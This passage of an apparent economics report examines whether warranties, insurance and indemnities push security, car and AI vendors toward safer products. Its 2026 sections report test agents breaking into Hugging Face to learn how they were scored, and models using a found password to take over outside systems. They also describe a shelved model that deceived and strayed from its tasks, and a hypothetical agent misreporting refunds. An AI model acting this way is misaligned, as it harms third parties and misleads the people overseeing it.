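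Most of the warranties also placed duties on the customer, often in vague terms such as "proper maintenance". Vendors that spelled out these duties tended to offer higher limits. One vendor required sole control of the product's security settings, which deals with moral hazard more reliably than a contractual duty to be careful.

Woods and Moore conclude that these warranties moved too little risk to vendors to fix the market for security products. The one benefit they found is that a vendor has to state what its product can't do. For example, a customer who reads that the backup company won't pay for stolen passwords learns that backups don't protect against password theft.

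Woods later tested whether products with warranties were better. He collected about 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and servers. The five products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, compared with 4.46 for the rest. The difference is highly significant if each rating counts as a separate observation, but only five products had a warranty, and those five may differ from the rest in other ways. Woods also notes that customers can't easily tell how many attacks a product has stopped, so their ratings partly reflect things like customer service.

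### How much a warranty has to cover

*Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) models how a warranty can both change what the vendor spends on security and signal quality to buyers.

Let z be that spending. In one of their numerical examples, a successful attack costs the customer 500, and the chance of one is

0.9 ÷ (0.9z + 1).

With no spending the chance is 90%, and each further unit of spending reduces it by less than the one before. If the warranty covers a share Ψ of the loss, the vendor chooses z to minimise its spending plus its expected payments:

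z + Ψ × 500 × 0.9 ÷ (0.9z + 1).

Their formula for the vendor's best choice gives these results:

| Share of loss covered | Vendor's spending | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss, whoever pays |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 90% | 450 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 45% | 224 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 14% | 71 |
| 50% | 14.7 | 6% | 32 |
| 100% | 21.2 | 4% | 22 |

In this model, a warranty that covers just 1% of the loss halves the risk, but the model assumes that a vendor with no warranty spends nothing on security because buyers can't see what it spends. Real vendors also spend on security to protect their reputations. If the vendor in the model already spent 10 for that reason, the warranty would have to cover about a quarter of the loss before claims alone justified spending more.

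The model also leaves out how careful customers are, so full coverage looks best. Woods and Simpson acknowledge that real vendors have to worry about careless customers and about a "cyber hurricane" in which many customers claim at once.

One of their results could help buyers estimate how often a vendor expects its product to fail. If the vendor doesn't mind risk and its profit stays the same, the price of extra coverage equals what it expects to pay out on that coverage. Suppose an attack would cost $100,000, and the vendor charges $300 more to cover another 10% of it. The vendor then expects to pay $300 on that $10,000, so it must think the chance of an attack is about 3%. To make this estimate, a buyer needs prices for the same product at two levels of coverage.

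### Current terms and known payouts

CrowdStrike's customers can't make that comparison because the company includes its warranty in subscriptions to Falcon Complete, a service in which CrowdStrike's own staff watch for attacks and respond to them. Customers can't negotiate the terms or buy the warranty separately. A higher limit is available only to customers who also have another CrowdStrike product.

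CrowdStrike (2018) launched the warranty with a promise of up to $1 million if a breach occurred within the protected environment. CrowdStrike's current *Falcon Complete Warranty* covers only ransomware. It pays $2,000 for each affected computer, up to $1 million or $2 million, so a customer with 60 affected computers can get at most $120,000. The customer must keep its computers at CrowdStrike's recommended settings or stricter ones at all times, run a recent version of the software, and use multi-factor authentication on internet-facing services.

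CrowdStrike seems to have paid very little under this promise. In 2022 it said it had never paid a claim, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz bets on community immunity for breach protection* (2022). In its annual report for the year to January 2026, CrowdStrike says it has had no material costs from its warranties and indemnities and has set nothing aside for them. A few payouts could be too small for a company of its size to call material. CrowdStrike also has insurance to reduce what it might owe under the Falcon Complete warranty.

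Coalition, an insurer with a competing product, treats the lack of claims as proof that such warranties are largely marketing. But a product that stopped nearly every attack would have the same claims record, and CrowdStrike doesn't report how many customers had attacks that the warranty didn't cover. Woods worked at Coalition when he wrote his 2023 paper.

CrowdStrike's most expensive known failure was a faulty update on 19 July 2024 that crashed Windows computers around the world. The warranty doesn't apply to it, because a crash isn't a ransomware attack. Over the next two financial years, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in related expenses, after insurance. Delta Air Lines sued, and a court let part of its case go ahead. Passengers whose flights were delayed or cancelled also sued, but a judge dismissed their case, and they have appealed. Lawsuits and unhappy customers now give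 CrowdStrike a strong financial reason to test its updates.

The terms of its competitor SentinelOne are at least as demanding. Under its *Breach Response Warranty*, SentinelOne reimburses customers for investigators, lawyers and system restoration, but only for work it approved beforehand and at rates up to $250 an hour. It doesn't pay for lost business. The customer has to report the breach within 48 hours of discovery and show that it had the right settings, offline backups and documented security training for its staff. SentinelOne won't pay if the attack was related to negligence by the customer's staff or to a computer without SentinelOne's software.

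A customer that meets all these conditions will probably have fewer breaches, but a small business that has just lost its files may struggle to prove that it met every one. SentinelOne also pays only if its own warranty provider covers the claim, so it may bear little of the cost.

Rubrik sells backups, and its warranty matches its product more closely. Under its *Recovery Warranty Agreement*, Rubrik pays when a customer can't recover Rubrik-protected data after a ransomware attack. The limit depends on how much data the customer protects and can reach $10 million (Rubrik's *Warranty 3.0*). The customer needs approval for expenses here too, but the warranty covers something Rubrik controls, and a failed recovery is easier to identify than the cause of a break-in.

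### Insurance that comes with a certificate

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to get organisations to adopt five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and defences against malicious software. An organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor checks the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical audit.

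Certified organisations based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies can also get cyber insurance from AIG if their turnover is below £20 million and the certificate covers the whole organisation. They have to opt in, but the certificate costs the same either way. IASME, which runs the scheme, says in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that the policy pays up to £25,000 for things like restoring data, lost profit, extortion and claims by other people. It doesn't cover money stolen electronically. The organisation pays the first £1,000 and has to keep installing updates.

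Because the limit is low, most organisations still have a good reason to be careful. IASME's *Access to incident response included with Cyber Essentials* (2025) puts the cost of a small breach at £10,000 to £30,000 and says that larger ones can easily exceed £60,000. A firm with a £60,000 breach would bear at least £35,000 of the cost. Firms can pay to raise the limit. A £100,000 limit costs £305.76 a year, including tax, for firms with revenue of up to £10 million, and £1,347.36 for those with revenue of £10 million to £20 million.

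Use of the scheme is growing quickly from a low base. Organisations obtained 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, about 20% more than the year before, according to government data in CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, compares these with the number of businesses that have employees:

| Size of business | Certificates | Share of businesses |
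|---|---:|---:|
| Large (250 or more employees) | 4,302 | 51.6% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 9,151 | 23.8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 16,237 | 7.4% |
| Micro (under 10) | 16,555 | 1.4% |

The shares are approximate, since some organisations hold several certificates and some aren't businesses. They do suggest that the free £25,000 of insurance isn't the main attraction, and that risky firms aren't signing up to get it, because uptake is highest among large employers, most of which earn too much to qualify. Applicants choose their reason for certifying from a list that doesn't include the insurance. The most common reason, at 40%, is to give customers confidence. About 30% want to improve their security in general, and 24% need the certificate for a commercial or government contract.

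### Why certified firms claim less

The government often cites insurance claims as evidence that Cyber Essentials works. Certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy but no certificate, according to an earlier official figure cited in CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). The NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, later put the figure at 92%, using data from the provider of the free insurance. At the scheme's tenth anniversary in 2024, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, quoted the 92% and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working", The Record reported.

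A gap that large probably reflects some real protection, but the gap alone isn't enough to tell how much. Suppose 5% of uncertified firms make a claim each year and only 0.4% of certified firms do, a rate 92% lower. If the certified firms were already careful, perhaps only 1% of them would have claimed without the certificate. The scheme would have reduced their claims by 60%, from 1% to 0.4%, and the rest of the gap would exist because the firms that applied were already careful.

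The 80% figure compares firms with the same insurance policy, which controls for what the policies cover but not for other differences between the firms. For example, a business with a capable IT manager is more likely both to apply for a certificate and to avoid being hacked.

The government's own evaluation gives some reason to think this matters. *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, who thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections without the scheme. The evaluation suggests that these organisations may be more inclined towards security to begin with, or may be overconfident about what they would have done. They also rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. The scheme may have made them more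 worried, or organisations that were already worried may have been more likely to join.

There is better evidence that the protections themselves work. A 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, cited by Pye Tait Consulting, found that the protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that without them none were dealt with. This result covers only vulnerabilities, though, and firms also lose money through mistakes, dishonest staff and well-planned attacks.

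The insurer could learn more from the firms behind the 24% of certificates that a contract required. Their reason for applying is less likely to be that they were already careful. If their claims fell sharply after certification, while those of similar firms without such contracts did not, the protections would explain most of the drop.

An AI vendor that covers only certified customers will have the same difficulty interpreting its claims data. For example, if the agents that ElevenLabs' customers certify to get coverage cause fewer losses, the certification tests may have made the agents safer, or careful businesses may have been more willing to take the tests. The vendor can set prices without knowing which explanation is right, but it needs to know before it makes certification compulsory, because careless businesses that are required to certify may not have the same low losses.

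### Carmakers that accept losses

Most driver-assistance systems can steer and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road and is responsible for any crash. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in May 2022, lets the driver look away while it is in control, as long as they take over when the car signals them to. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes that the system caused while in control.

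Mercedes's statement covers less than an insurance policy would. In Germany the car owner's compulsory insurance still pays the people injured in a crash, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from Mercedes if the system was defective. A driver who ignored a request to take over could still be liable. Mercedes would probably have owed much of this money under product liability law anyway, but its statement made it harder to blame the driver for looking away.

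Mercedes also controls when drivers can use Drive Pilot. At first it ran only on suitable stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h, and it wouldn't switch on in bad weather or in tunnels. A camera checks that the driver is still able to respond, and if the driver doesn't take over when prompted, the car stops. The car also records when the system was on, which makes it harder to dispute whether the driver or the system was driving.

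These limits leave little scope for moral hazard. An owner who becomes more reckless because Mercedes has accepted responsibility still can't use Drive Pilot at 130 km/h in the rain, though they might neglect the tyres or fall asleep. An airline, by contrast, can usually decide how large a refund its AI agent may send.

It is hard to say how much of Mercedes's caution came from the prospect of paying for crashes. International rules for such systems also capped their speed at 60 km/h until January 2023, when the cap rose to 130 km/h. Mercedes kept its own limit at 60 km/h for about two more years, then raised it only to 95 km/h. Expected claims may have been one reason, but Mercedes also had to make the system work at higher speeds and get it approved. In early 2026, Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because of high costs and modest demand.

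In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for losses caused by automated parking in its cars in China that have its God's Eye driver-assistance system. Owners could take a damaged car to BYD's after-sales service without claiming on their own insurance, so the accident wouldn't raise their premiums. The promise covered only parking, where cars move slowly and most accidents just damage bodywork.

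Other Chinese carmakers have sold coverage for driver assistance on the road, usually backed by an insurer. Xpeng, for example, offered a package for 239 yuan a year (about $33) with a limit of 1 million yuan. The most important precaution is watching the road, which the driver still has to do and the carmaker can't do for them. Because the package is optional, it may appeal most to people who plan to use the system a lot. Including the coverage in the price of every car would avoid that selection problem, but drivers would still be tempted to stop watching the road.

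Neither Mercedes nor BYD appears to have published figures on the claims it has paid.

### Whether the promises changed the products

BYD's promise shows that narrow coverage can still give a seller a strong incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a million covered cars each park themselves 300 times a year, and an accident costs $1,000. If one attempt in 100,000 goes wrong, the promise costs $3 million a year, or $3 per car. If one in 1,000 goes wrong, it costs $300 million a year. At that rate, a carmaker would have to fix the software or withdraw the promise. BYD presumably knew its failure rate before it made the offer, so the promise may have done more to reveal that the system was already good than to improve it.

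The security warranties put much less pressure on the vendor. CrowdStrike's has cost it almost nothing, and the clearest changes since 2018 are in the contract, which now covers only ransomware and has a higher maximum payout. There is no sign that the prospect of claims led CrowdStrike to improve the software. The warranty may have changed customers' behavior more, since they must keep the recommended settings to qualify.

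The insurance in Cyber Essentials puts no direct pressure on the scheme's designers, because AIG pays the claims. It has given the government useful data, but certification required the five protections whether or not the holder was insured.

Carmakers went furthest, promising to pay for nearly everything that goes wrong in a small set of situations. They could do this because they control both the system and the conditions in which it runs. Security products run on customers' networks, where other vendors' software, employees' passwords and determined attackers also affect the outcome, so security companies advertised protection against a large problem but excluded most of the ways it could happen. The vendor of an AI agent that sends refunds could follow either model. If it blocked refunds above $200, it could afford to pay for every mistaken one below that amount, and its claims bill would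 depend mostly on how well its agent worked.

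## Whether claim costs have changed AI vendors' conduct

AI vendors have promised since late 2023 to cover copyright claims against their business customers. If expected claims lead vendors to improve their models, there should be some evidence of it by now, at least for copyright, but so far there is very little. The largest known payment came from a lawsuit against a developer itself, and the most drastic safety measures of 2026 followed failures that no customer indemnity covers.

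### What claims cost compared with revenue

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains more than 90 pages of the required warnings to investors about what could seriously harm the company. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) picks out three that concern claims: uncapped indemnities, the rising cost of insuring directors and officers, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover.

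Anthropic agreed to the settlement in 2025, after rightsholders accused it of infringing copyright when it gathered text to train its models. Tufts Now calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. Anthropic owed none of this money under an indemnity, because the rightsholders sued Anthropic rather than its customers.

Even so, the settlement is small relative to Anthropic's revenue and money on hand. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the settlement equals about eight days' sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July.

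| Figure | Amount | The $1.5 billion settlement as a share of it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's short-term computing costs, third quarter | $5 billion | 30% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | 9% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, July | $100 billion | 1.5% |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy computing | $895.4 billion | 0.2% |

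The comparison makes Anthropic look a little better than it should, because it was a much smaller company when it agreed to pay. Even in May 2026 it put its annualised revenue at only $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and the settlement was about 3% of that. Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that it couldn't afford another such settlement. Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of the loss was an accounting effect, because Anthropic's shares became more valuable and it had to revalue notes that convert into them. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

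No payment to a customer under an AI indemnity appears to be public. Vendors may still have made some, because a vendor that takes over a customer's defence can settle the claim, and both sides usually prefer to keep the terms confidential.

A vendor's accounts may not show the claim costs it expects. Under US accounting rules, a company sets money aside for a claim only when a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance each year of owing $5 billion under its indemnities. Its expected claim cost is $100 million a year, which could justify a good deal of safety work, but its reserve would be zero.

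A vendor that only wanted to maximise profit would spend $50 million to avoid $60 million in claims, whatever its revenue. In practice, managers have limited attention and may give little of it to small sums. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, $100 million is about half a day's revenue, and a company that has just spent $5 billion on short-term computing has more obvious ways to save money.

### How much insurance AI developers can get

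Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes its warning that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

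Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the limits of its liability policies. Trout's conversations with insurers, described earlier, suggest that insurers would be unwilling to cover much more than $500 million for one developer. If Anthropic had held that much insurance against the copyright claim and its insurers had paid the full amount, it would still have had to pay $1 billion itself.

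Anthropic in effect insures itself against most large claims. It could do this formally through a captive or just pay from its bank account, and its incentive to prevent claims would be about the same, since no outside insurer takes the loss. The shortage of insurance therefore helps safety up to a point. In the investment condition, a developer that can insure only a small part of its claims has a low r, so it keeps most of the savings from preventing them.

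The earlier worry about developers that can't pay is also smaller for a company of Anthropic's size, since a $20 billion liability would use up about 15% of the money it has on hand. But Anthropic has promised much of its future revenue to computing suppliers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that some of those agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. A disaster that caused $20 billion in claims would probably also drive customers away, so Anthropic would have to pay the claims and its computing bills from a shrinking income.

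The rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance may not reflect the risks of unsafe AI. These policies pay when investors and others sue a company's leaders. Premiums usually rise when any company goes public, so Anthropic's might have risen just as much if its models had been perfectly safe.

Insurers could also influence developers indirectly, through the policies that customers hold. In 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation reviewed incident databases, federal lawsuits and the policy wording that insurers file with US state regulators. They found that most insurers have not declared a position on AI losses (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). An insurer that has not decided whether it covers AI agents can hardly offer customers a discount for choosing safer ones.

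Ordinary policies that are silent on AI may hold more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to a report described in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). The report is by AIUC, which sells dedicated AI insurance, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of these ordinary policies paid for an airline's mistaken refunds, the insurer could try to recover the money from the AI vendor. But the insurer would normally get only the rights its customer had, so a cap on the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees would limit the insurer's claim too.

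### Whether indemnities led to better copyright filters

Copyright is the fairest test of whether claim costs lead vendors to improve safety, because vendors' promises to cover copyright claims are broad and several have no cap. Vendors can also reduce the risk, for example by licensing their training data or blocking output that matches a protected text.

Under their contracts, Microsoft and AWS indemnify only customers who keep the filters on. This shows that the vendors thought the filters useful against claims, but not that they built or improved them because of the indemnities.

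It is hard to tell whether the cost of indemnity claims has changed vendors' conduct, because a rightsholder can also sue the vendor directly. Suppose an AI product reproduces several pages of a novel and an airline prints them in its in-flight magazine. The novelist could sue the airline, in which case the vendor would pay under the indemnity, or sue the vendor, or do both. A filter that blocked those pages would prevent both the indemnity claim and the direct suit.

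Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year and prevents $40 million in direct claims and $2 million in indemnity claims. The vendor would build it even without promising to indemnify its customers. If the filter prevented only $9 million in direct claims, it would be worth building only because the indemnity claims raised the savings to $11 million. An outsider who sees only the finished filter can't tell whether the indemnity was the reason the vendor built it.

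Anthropic's settlement is weak evidence on whether claim costs change vendors' conduct, because it concerned how the company obtained training text. Filtering the model's output would not have prevented that claim. Anthropic would have needed to acquire the text differently, years before any customer used the model. According to ConductAtlas, its indemnity also covers customers against claims over training data, so better sourcing would reduce claims against both Anthropic and its customers. But with $1.5 billion at stake in a direct lawsuit, the added risk from customers' claims probably gives Anthropic little extra reason to be careful.

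A researcher could try to separate the two influences by comparing an indemnified product, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, with one from the same vendor that isn't on the list of indemnified products, such as ChatGPT Business. The test would give each product the opening lines of a few hundred copyrighted books and measure how much of the following text it reproduced. If the indemnified product reproduced less, the indemnity would be a plausible reason. A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret, since a vendor worried about indemnity claims might find it simplest to improve the model that all its customers use.

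Comparing changes over time would be a better test. Suppose the services that AWS added to its indemnity in 2026 began to copy less protected text shortly before they were covered, while similar services that remained uncovered did not. The indemnity would then probably explain the improvement. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

AI vendors' clearest response to expected copyright claims so far has been in their contracts. OpenAI, for example, released Prompt-to-Voice but excluded its synthetic voices from the indemnity. The exclusion was presumably much cheaper than making sure that no voice would ever resemble a real performer's, and it left the customer with the risk.

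### Which harms reach court

Customers' claims may have had little influence on vendors' conduct because there have been so few. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images of real people) and copyright disputes stand out in the data, while businesses that deploy somebody else's AI "barely register".

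The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced a larger count with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI insurance. They found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). About 12% alleged patent infringement and 11% copyright infringement. The number of new cases grew by 59% from 2023 to 2024 and by 137% the following year.

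Gallagher Re also concludes that businesses deploying AI bear most of the risk, even though they rarely appear in the list of lawsuits. This can happen because vendors' contracts leave most losses with the customer, and a customer that simply absorbs a loss never appears in such a list. In a 2026 Gallagher survey cited by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI.

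The contracts help keep these losses out of court. The airline whose refund agent cost it $250,000 can recover at most $30,000 from its vendor, so if a lawsuit would cost $100,000, the airline would lose money even by winning. It might complain, ask for a credit on its next bill or switch vendors, but it won't sue. The small number of cases is therefore poor evidence of how much customers lose. It does suggest that vendors pay very little in claims for those losses, and their spending on safety should respond to the claims they pay rather than to what their customers lose.

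Two cases that Rosanes describes show how large AI losses can fall outside built-in coverage. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate senior executives of the engineering firm Arup, and an employee in Hong Kong sent them HK$200 million, or about $25 million. No AI product that Arup had bought failed, and if a vendor supplied the deepfake tools, its customers were the criminals.

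In the second case, the US solar installer Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million. It alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, contained false claims about its business. The alleged failure resembles Air Canada's in that an AI system gave the public false information. But Google published the summaries itself, so it has no business customer to indemnify or blame. If Wolf River won, defamation law would give Google a strong reason to make AI Overviews more accurate.

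When a business customer stands between the developer and whoever is harmed, the customer and the developer are likely to argue about fault. In its report, AIUC expects businesses to blame the developer, and developers to answer that the customer set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. Each time a developer succeeds with that defense, the amount it can expect to pay falls.

### Who would have paid for the 2026 break-ins

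In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

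Anthropic had similar incidents on a smaller scale. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during testing with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model that was stuck on its task came across a stored password and gained administrator control of another organisation's system. It also gathered further credentials, altered some settings and looked at personal data belonging to one individual. According to Anthropic, the models showed no sign of trying to escape human oversight, and the company has informed all those affected.

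None of the coverage described so far would have paid for Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI had no customer to indemnify, and nobody was alleging infringement. Performance guarantees and tied insurance policies cover products that customers are using, and these agents were still being tested. Hugging Face could claim on its own cyber insurance, if it had any, or sue OpenAI. OpenAI's liability insurance might then cover the claim, depending on its exclusions.

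Releasing the agents first would have changed little. Suppose an airline's agent broke into a supplier's system while trying to correct an invoice. The supplier could sue the airline. The airline's contract with its AI vendor would make the airline responsible for what its agent did, and the vendor's indemnity still wouldn't apply.

In the investment condition, f was zero for these losses, so the cost of customers' covered claims gave OpenAI no reason to isolate its agents properly. Any financial reason to do so came from direct liability, the reactions of customers and investors, and the authorities.

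California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A developer is easier to hold responsible for a harm it should have expected. If the state wins, other developers will have more reason to contain their models during testing, when customer coverage doesn't apply.

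### Why developers paused and held back models

Developers did change their behaviour in 2026, in ways that cost them money:

| Developer | What it did | When | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Shelved a model due for release in October | Reported 28 September | The model fell short in alignment tests |
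| Anthropic | Held off pre-training a new base model for more than a month | Disclosed 26 October | Better protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property |
| Anthropic | Suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training environments | Disclosed 26 October | Models had entered outside systems |

OpenAI described its pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause came after the Hugging Face break-in but nearly two months before California sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused it, though the expectation of one could have. OpenAI's lawyers presumably saw the danger of a lawsuit in July, and a second escape soon after the first would have been hard to defend in court. But OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and had other reasons to stop, including not knowing what they might do next.

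The shelved model is the most interesting case for built-in coverage because OpenAI intended to sell it. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Both faults would have harmed customers. An airline's agent, for example, might have issued refunds without permission and then misreported them.

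Yet OpenAI's contract would have left nearly all of those losses with the airline, so expected indemnity claims are a poor explanation for the decision. OpenAI may have feared losing customers, facing direct lawsuits or attracting more attention from regulators so soon after the break-in. Or its staff may have applied the company's safety standards because they believed in them. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release for the sake of alignment without having promised to pay for the model's mistakes, but not how often, or whether broader coverage would have led OpenAI to find the faults earlier.

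A simpler explanation for Anthropic's month-long delay is that it wanted to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are among its most valuable property, and a thief could use them to compete with it or to cause harm, so Anthropic would want to protect them even if nobody could sue it. The suspended tests are more plausibly connected with liability, since the models had entered systems belonging to people who might sue, but Anthropic also needed to stop the models from doing so again.

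Sellers (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had also delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI (*Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). A developer that bears the cost of a delay alone has good reason to want its rivals to face the same rules. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

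Delaying a new model can easily cost a vendor more than it saves in indemnity claims. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose a delay costs it 3% of one month's revenue, or about $170 million, and the extra safety work halves its covered claims for a year. Without that work, covered claims would have to total about $340 million that year for the savings alone to justify the delay. Nothing public suggests that any AI vendor's indemnity claims are close to that.

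Anthropic said in its filing that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations showed the need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Such statements are an uncertain guide to what a company will do, because lawyers write them partly to prevent investors from later complaining that they weren't warned. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

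Anthropic's legal form might also have contributed to its delays, regardless of claim costs. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty makes a pause that loses money easier to defend.

AI vendors faced other pressures at the same time. The US Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, for material on consumer protection, privacy and product safety. In November a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models (Novak Jones, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development*). A developer can't budget for a court order like that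 as it would for claims, and no insurer could make up for it.

A pause in September or November can't be traced to any one pressure, because so many were acting at once. Better evidence would be a developer tightening its safeguards soon after taking on more of its customers' losses, while rivals facing the same lawsuits and regulators did not tighten theirs. No large developer has yet promised to cover enough of its customers' losses to allow that comparison.

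### When a liability cap might fail

Vendors could have to pay for more of their agents' mistakes than they promised to cover. Anthropic told investors that customers and users might bring claims over rogue agents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The company also warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. An agent with deep access to a customer's systems could delete data or make payments that are difficult to reverse.

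Courts haven't settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, which affects whether a developer can be liable without having been careless. They also haven't settled when an agent's action legally binds the business that deployed it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that responsibility lies with the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

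Even a modest chance that courts will ignore liability caps could matter more than the indemnities do. In the earlier example, a vendor with capped liability bore 12% of its customers' losses and would not pay $50 million for alignment work that prevented $200 million of them. If it thought there was a 20% chance of having to pay in full, it would expect to bear about 30% of the losses on average. The work would then save it $59 million and be worth doing. A 15% chance would be just enough to justify the work.

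The vendor could also respond by strengthening its legal position. Claude for Financial Advisors, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, gives some idea of how a developer behaves where mistakes are expensive. Almazora reports that investment recommendations, client messages and compliance decisions remain subject to human review. Anthropic recommends a plan with audit logs, and a compliance feature checks the wording of client messages against the marketing rule for US investment advisers.

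Some of these features should prevent harm. A person who reads a recommendation before it goes out may catch a bad one, and the logs could help Anthropic and the adviser find out what went wrong. The same features would also help Anthropic argue that a loss was the adviser's fault. Advisers need most of them anyway to satisfy their own regulator, so Anthropic might have included them just to make the sale.

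## Contract terms that limit bad selection and carelessness

A vendor that promised to pay for its AI agents' mistakes would need protection against reckless customers who sign up for the coverage and careful ones who relax once they have it. Insurers have contract terms for both problems, which differ mainly in how much the payer has to know.

| Term | What it mainly limits | What the payer has to know |
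|---|---|---|
| Price by type and volume of use | Adverse selection, overuse | What the agent does and how often |
| Retention | Moral hazard | The size of each loss |
| Narrower coverage for high-stakes tasks | Both | Which task caused the loss |
| Required safeguards | Moral hazard | Whether the safeguard was on at the time |
| Certification before coverage | Adverse selection | How the agent performs in tests |
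| Monitoring with power to block | Moral hazard | What the agent is about to do |
| Premium based on the vendor's measured safety | Carelessness by the vendor | Whether each new version is safer |

### Prices that follow use

If coverage costs more for a payment agent than for one that searches documents, cautious customers stop subsidising risky ones. Charging for each task also makes customers think before handing over more tasks. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, such prices came much closer to expected losses than a flat price did.

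*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) argues for usage-based prices as part of a detailed plan for insuring AI agents. Only Trout, one of its 37 authors, vouches for every claim. Fifteen of the authors work for companies that would gain from a larger market for this insurance: AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and the risk modeller Moody's Analytics. One works for Anthropic and one for OpenAI, and most of the others are academics and policy researchers.

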